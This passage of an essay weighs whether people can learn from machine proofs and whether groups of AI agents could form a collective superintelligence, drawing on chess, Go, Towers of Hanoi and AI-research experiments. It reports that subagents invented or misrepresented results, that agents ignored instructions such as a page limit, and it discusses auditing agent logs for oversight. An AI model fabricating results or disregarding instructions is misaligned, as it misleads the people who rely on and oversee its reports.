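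People understand a machine's proof better in larger pieces than step by step. Before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu used Claude on a simpler equation, which describes fluid seeping through a porous material. In *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), they say that Claude's first version was overly complicated and that they simplified it with many ideas of their own. Gamburd reports that Buckmaster could explain the main ideas of his related work with Alpöge to Terence Tao in half an hour by phone.

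People can also test part of a proof without re-deriving it. In *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport*, Scardicchio and Sondhi (2026) tested a difficult proof by human mathematicians about chains of quantum particles. The proof applies a series of transformations and shows that all of them succeed with at least a certain small probability. They ran the transformations on a computer for chains of up to 32 particles and measured how often each stage failed. The failure rates fell quickly from stage to stage, as the proof requires. The probability of success was six to seven orders of magnitude above the proof's guaranteed minimum, which checking the inequalities alone would not have revealed. Scardicchio and Sondhi suggest testing machine proofs the same way.

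*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for comparing AI systems that requires less of people. As in debate, a person may only have to decide whether one alleged error is real. But someone who rejects a false lemma because of a counterexample may learn nothing about the rest of the argument.

Re-deriving a proof takes time, and somebody has to want to do it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) discusses a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one polynomial transformation can undo another. An AI model helped find the counterexample in July 2026. A short calculation confirms it, but Tao thought it looked like a "massive miracle" when presented this way, and he wrote out an explanation as an exercise for himself.

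Tao has also noticed that AI solutions often lead to fewer seminars, collaborations and newcomers than human ones, partly because the people who prompted the system can't answer questions about the result. Chuma and colleagues quote Grant Sanderson as saying that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem". To address this, Park proposes paying mathematicians to spend time at institutes understanding major machine proofs, and expecting them to produce an explanation instead of a new theorem.

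All of this is consistent with universality, which assumes that people have unlimited time. But it also means that many machine proofs may go unexplained, even if people could understand them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Lei and Ren chose the proof they wanted to explain. A more direct way to test whether people can learn from machines is to teach people something that only a machine has learned. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025). AlphaZero is a program that became stronger than any person at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

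AlphaZero's network turns each position it considers into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the lists for lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with those for lines it rejected, and looked for directions in this space of numbers that separated the two. They treated each such direction as a possible concept. To test whether a concept could be taught, they gave examples of it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and checked whether that version then chose better moves in new positions. They also kept only concepts that AlphaZero's own games captured better than human games did.

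Four top grandmasters then took part. Each first solved, without help, a set of positions that illustrated several concepts. Next, they studied similar positions along with AlphaZero's moves, but without an explanation in words. Finally, they solved new positions based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

All four grandmasters did better in the last stage than in the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each stage had only 12 or 16 positions, so these gains amount to one to five extra positions. If nobody had learned anything and each player had been as likely to improve as to get worse, all four would have improved about one time in sixteen. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the task.

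The result still favours universality a little. The concepts came from a machine trained without human games, and the players seem to have applied some of them to new positions after a short period of study. But the researchers had already removed the concepts that a weaker network could not learn, so the experiment did not test whether people could learn those. The players may also have chosen AlphaZero's moves without knowing why they were good. For example, a grandmaster could have recognised a type of position in which AlphaZero gives up material without being able to say what it gains in return.

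### What Go players learned

The evidence from Go covers far more people. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier program from the same company, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used a modern Go program to estimate how much each move raised or lowered the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice.

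The quality of professional Go had changed little for decades, but rose clearly after AlphaGo. Players also departed more often from earlier players' sequences, and their new moves were better than new moves before AlphaGo. Go players had studied the game for centuries, so they had not lacked time or interest, but they seem to have needed to be shown that moves they had dismissed were good.

Copying could explain part of the improvement. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues found that the gains were largest early in the game. The same positions often recur in the opening, so a player can memorise a program's replies. Memorising helps much less later in the game, because most positions are new.

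However, an earlier paper by Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Minkyung Kim found that seeing AlphaGo's moves was not enough to improve professionals' play. Their play improved after they gained access to open programs such as Leela Zero, which show ratings for alternative moves and predictions of how the game will continue. A player who has memorised a move can come to understand it by asking such a program what would happen if the opponent replied differently, and by continuing to ask until the answer makes sense.

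Records of moves can't show how many players did this. A better test would have the opponent answer a fashionable opening with a weak move that the program would never play. A professional who understands the opening should see how to punish that move, while one who has only memorised the opening has no reply prepared.

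## Could groups of machines do the same at larger scale?

Grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, which is a single program, but the repository argument is about groups. None of its premises requires the members to be human. If a store of knowledge works for people even though nobody understands all of it, a store that machines fill and use could work the same way. As long as the machines get the pieces right, mark them as reliable and build on them, the group can reach results that no machine in it could work out alone.

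This conclusion only compares the group with its own members. To conclude that groups of machines would outdo groups of people, we would also have to show that the machines would be more numerous, faster, better at passing results to one another or better at producing the pieces. Evidence for one of these advantages is not evidence for the others. For example, a million fast copies of a mediocre chemist might still be worse at chemistry than a good university department.

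### Collective and quality superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes collective superintelligence from quality superintelligence. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform every existing mind or group across many very general domains. A group of machines that only matched today's scientific community would not qualify. A quality superintelligence is a system at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Sotala notes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that Bostrom illustrates this difference in kind with animals, which cannot reach human abilities however intensively people train them.

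According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, a collective is best at work that its members can divide up and do at the same time. Suppose a project takes one researcher 100 days, and ten of those days are spent on steps that must be done in order. Even a million researchers would need slightly more than ten days, because they could share only the other 90. One researcher who thought a hundred times faster would need one day.

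A larger group also doesn't help if none of its members can form the idea a problem requires, as with the Humean minds that could never think of atoms. A quality superintelligence might form that idea. The repository argument therefore supports the possibility of collective superintelligence but doesn't bear on quality superintelligence. Deutsch would add that a mind could be better than ours only by having more speed and memory. But Bostrom thinks each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the other. A large group of ordinary machine researchers might design a better mind, so a limit on what the group can do directly may not last.

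### How machine groups could differ from human ones

The 2022 comparison of chimpanzees, humans and a superintelligence also lists advantages a machine would have, including a larger working memory and the ability to pursue many lines of thought at once. Bostrom adds that people could copy digital minds and that some of these minds could share memories. The evidence for these advantages varies widely.

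Copying is the best established. In the ten-lemma example, training a replacement for person 7 takes ten years, whereas a second copy of a trained model needs only a computer to run on. Companies already run many copies of one model at once. Copying could also prevent losses like the one that happened with Fogbank when the experts retired, as long as somebody kept the files and could still run them. But a copy has only what the original had learned when the copy was made, and one copy's later discoveries help the others only if they are shared in a form the others can use. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by the research institute Epoch AI in which leading models could keep notes on what they had learned from a complex board game. After 30 attempts, they played no better.

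People lose some of what they know when they put it into words or demonstrations to share it. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that a pigeon in a flock cannot work directly on information in another pigeon's brain. Machines might escape this limit. Two copies of a model encode information in the same way, so one could in principle send the other the numbers it has computed instead of a description. However, the agents in the two experiments described below exchanged text, so the results are not evidence that sharing internal states helps.

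Language models can take in far more text at once than a person can keep in mind, so a machine might understand an explanation with 10,000 interacting parts, which no person could see as a whole. But a model may use text badly even when it has all of it available. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) note in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that answers become less reliable as the amount of text grows. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested increasingly ignored their instructions, including a page limit, over projects lasting several days.

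Machines can easily run many lines of work at once, but how much this helps depends on the work. In Meyerson and colleagues' method, several copies of a model can vote on a move simultaneously, but the next move depends on the result, so adding copies doesn't shorten the sequence. In one run that Kirgis and colleagues describe, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol directed several agents at once. The model spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days and left almost 100 hours of the allotted time unused.

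### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues showed that a group of machines can succeed where one would almost certainly fail. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a pile of discs that get smaller towards the top. The player has to move the pile from the first peg to the third, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Two discs take three moves: the small disc goes to the middle peg, the large one to the third, and the small one on top of it. In general, n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. They used 20 discs, which take 1,048,575 moves.

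GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, produced one move per request. Each request contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disc, the model had to move that disc one peg to the right, or from the third peg back to the first. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disc. The model returned its move and the new position, which went into the next request. It had no record of anything earlier.

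The model made an error on roughly one move in 1,000, which would be excellent on an ordinary test. At that rate, a single run through the puzzle would contain about 1,000 errors, and the chance of an error-free run is less than one in 10⁴⁵⁰.

The researchers therefore requested each move repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. They used k = 3, so three matching answers in a row settled a move. If the first three votes split two to one, the voting continued until some answer led by three. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

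pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance that every move is right. For p = 0.999, the results are:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of error on one move | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35 per cent |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9 per cent |

The required lead grows very slowly. Squaring the number of moves only about doubles it.

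The formula assumes that votes are independent, which is not quite true. The researchers noticed that when an answer was very long or in the wrong format, the model's reasoning had often gone wrong. They discarded such answers and asked the model again, partly because they expected these answers to repeat the same errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) were wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

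With these precautions, the system got every move right. Move 10,241 was the hardest and took 18 votes. The request listed each pile from the bottom up, and some answers treated the bottom disc of one pile as the top one, so the move they gave was illegal.

This is strong evidence that unreliable members can together carry out a very long procedure. It provides little evidence about discovery, because the researchers supplied the procedure, already divided into steps that the model could do. The copies were in much the same position as the clerks running a Turing machine. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which they mostly left for later. In a small further experiment, models also chose how to divide up multiplications, which people have known how to do for centuries. With enough votes, the models solved all the problems with five-digit numbers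 and about 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers.

Voting could even suppress a discovery, because it favours the most common answer and a new idea usually occurs to only a few members at first. If 40 per cent of votes are for the right answer and 60 per cent are for one wrong answer, the right answer wins 23 per cent of the time when the required lead is k = 3 votes, and less than 2 per cent when k = 10. But if a reliable test can recognise the right idea, one success is enough. An idea that comes up in 1 per cent of attempts has a 99 per cent chance of coming up at least once in 500. This may be one reason machines have made so much progress on theorems, since Lean can test every attempt.

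### Agents as researchers

Most research has no such test. AI companies report good results from agents that do AI research, but these are reports about their own products, mostly on tasks that a computer can score. Kirgis and colleagues mention several:

- OpenAI claimed in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. The company's 81-page report on the model does not mention this.
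- Anthropic pointed to Claude's rising success rate in "open-ended" programming sessions, with a language model as the judge.
- Prime Intellect reported that its agents had beaten its human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model.
- Wen and colleagues reported that agents working in parallel had done better than people, in a limited comparison, at using a weaker model to train a stronger one.

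Some machine-written papers have also passed peer review. Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a 2025 workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance. But anyone can submit many papers and report only the ones that succeed, and reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same submissions, the results suggested that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

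Kirgis and colleagues ran a different test, using research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when the data a model receives differ from its training data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on using the model and further credit for experiments. It could delegate work to subagents and ask AI reviewers for criticism. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's write-ups.

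They gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done the engineering almost without help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that crashed. This surprised the study's collaborators. Nine of the eleven had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the authors' own. But the agents abandoned the most ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and never started again. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested a few possible signals, which failed, and argued that no useful signal existed. One human author called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".

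More agents would probably not have helped. Both runs ended with more than half of their model budget unspent, and AI reviewers had already found many of the faults that the authors later criticised. The group had stored the right criticism, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing direction.

The experiment provides some support for the idea that a group of machines can verify the pieces of its work. The researchers found five cases in which subagents invented or misrepresented results. The lead agent, which had been instructed to check their work, caught all five.

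The study covered only two papers, and a rerun of one with GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model and plan to repeat the experiment with newer models. Their results are therefore evidence about certain agents in mid-2026 and don't settle what groups of machines could ever do.

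### Where adding agents stops helping

The engineer Fred Brooks warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because newcomers need training and everyone has more people to talk to. Agents seem to have a similar problem. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, keeping the tools, prompts and computing power the same. Once a single agent did well enough on a task, coordinating several brought diminishing returns. Working in groups also seemed to add overhead on tasks that involve many tools. Errors spread more in groups without central checking than in those with a coordinator.

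*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reviewed studies in which the gains levelled off or reversed as researchers added agents. Explanations include duplicated work, too little variety and growing coordination costs. But few studies of software development have examined group size and coordination together, so it is unclear how far the limit could rise with better organisation.

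Human science may have a similar limit. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, a commenter claimed, based on his own unpublished analysis, that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation, since scientists cannot be aware of most of what others produce. A physicist replied that the problems had become harder. Early experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, needed little more than the sheet and a few wires. Some years later, a publishable experiment could involve stacking several fragile layers without letting the wrong ones touch.

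The two explanations have different consequences for machines. If the main obstacle is that nobody can read everything, machines that read far more could help a lot. If the easy discoveries are gone, each new one will be harder than the last for machines too.

### Do copies make the same mistakes?

Another objection is that a million copies of one expert may provide little more than one opinion. Pilgrim and colleagues use the standard result that averaging n estimates with independent errors divides their variance, a measure of how widely the errors spread, by n. Copies of a model have the same training, so their errors are likely to be related. If the correlation between any two members' errors is r, and each member's variance is σ², the variance of the average is

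σ²(r + (1 − r)/n).

With r = 0.2, even a million copies are no better than five members with independent errors.

Engineers can try to reduce the correlation by rewording questions, discarding suspicious answers or mixing different models, and some of these methods work. When Meyerson and colleagues requested the same 10,000 moves twice, no move was wrong both times. In the full puzzle, they found more repeated errors than they would expect if errors were independent, but stricter rules for discarding answers removed some of them.

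Errors of judgement may be harder to remove. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI's model made nearly all the same kinds of mistake as Anthropic's, possibly because the two had learned from much of the same text. Mixing models from different companies may therefore add less variety than it seems to. But human experts also share textbooks and fashions, so it is fairer to compare groups of models with real scientific communities than with perfectly independent judges.

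### Knowledge that comes from contact with the world

Machines that can only read and reason will also lack knowledge that nobody has written down. The 2023 Understanding AI essay *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* gives the example of Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. A student who has learned physics from 20 textbooks would not become superhuman by reading 180 more. The essay also cites the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that knowledge of how best to use resources is scattered among people who know their own circumstances. Much of this knowledge is not in any public text.

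Bostrom replied in an interview for the essay that a cleverer designer can choose designs that tolerate uncertainty. Lego bricks, for example, click into place without anyone measuring them. Such designs could make many experiments unnecessary, but the essay still predicts that most of the work of invention will be trial and error. Sotala agrees that prediction has limits, since small errors in a weather forecast grow with time, but points out that people may be far from those limits.

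Machines can also run experiments. If 1,600 automated laboratories each tested one of Edison's 1,600 materials, they could finish in about the time it takes to test one. But extra laboratories cannot speed up a slow process. A million observers would have had to wait as long as one to see the harm from a disease as slow as kuru, unless they discovered the cause another way.

The quality of feedback matters too. Sotala cites research in which experience led to good performance among weather forecasters, who soon find out whether they were right, but not among clinical psychologists. In a field with poor feedback, machines might add mistakes to their store faster than people do.

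### Could people use such a store, and why would they trust it?

People could use a store of knowledge made by machines much as a nurse uses warfarin, without knowing how the machines found the answers. But they would need some reason to believe the answers.

Sometimes they can check the answer itself. A short program can replay the million moves of the Hanoi solution and confirm that each is legal and that all the discs end up on the third peg. Nobody then has to trust the copies that voted. Lean can similarly check a formal proof, but most questions in medicine or politics have no such check.

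A good record is another reason for trust, but it may count for less with machines than with people. We expect a surgeon who can perform a very difficult operation to manage an easy one. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that AI abilities are unlikely to follow such familiar patterns. A system may combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, even within one subject. Its excellent answers to one kind of question would then be poor evidence about its answers to another kind, and a silly mistake would not show that its other answers are bad. People would need a separate record for each kind of question they wanted to ask.

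They could also inspect how the group reached its answer. Meyerson and colleagues think that small steps make this easier, because people can audit each member separately and limit what it sees. But harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful plan, as Yudkowsky worried. Inspection also requires a record that people can read. Kirgis and colleagues found the five cases of invented or misrepresented results by reading the agents' logs. Those cases would have been much harder to find if the agents had exchanged internal states instead of text.

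Separate organisations could build stores with different models and data, as ATLAS and CMS built different detectors. Agreement between the stores would be reassuring to the extent that their errors were independent.

Finally, people could rely on machines to review one another's work. The reviewing subagent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues never accepted a draft, and the human authors rejected both papers too. This agreement does not establish that the subagent has good judgement, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. People could test the reviewer by mixing in good human-written papers without identifying them, but only if they could tell good papers from bad ones themselves. To trust the reviewer on results that no person can judge, they would have to assume that it is just as reliable on harder material.
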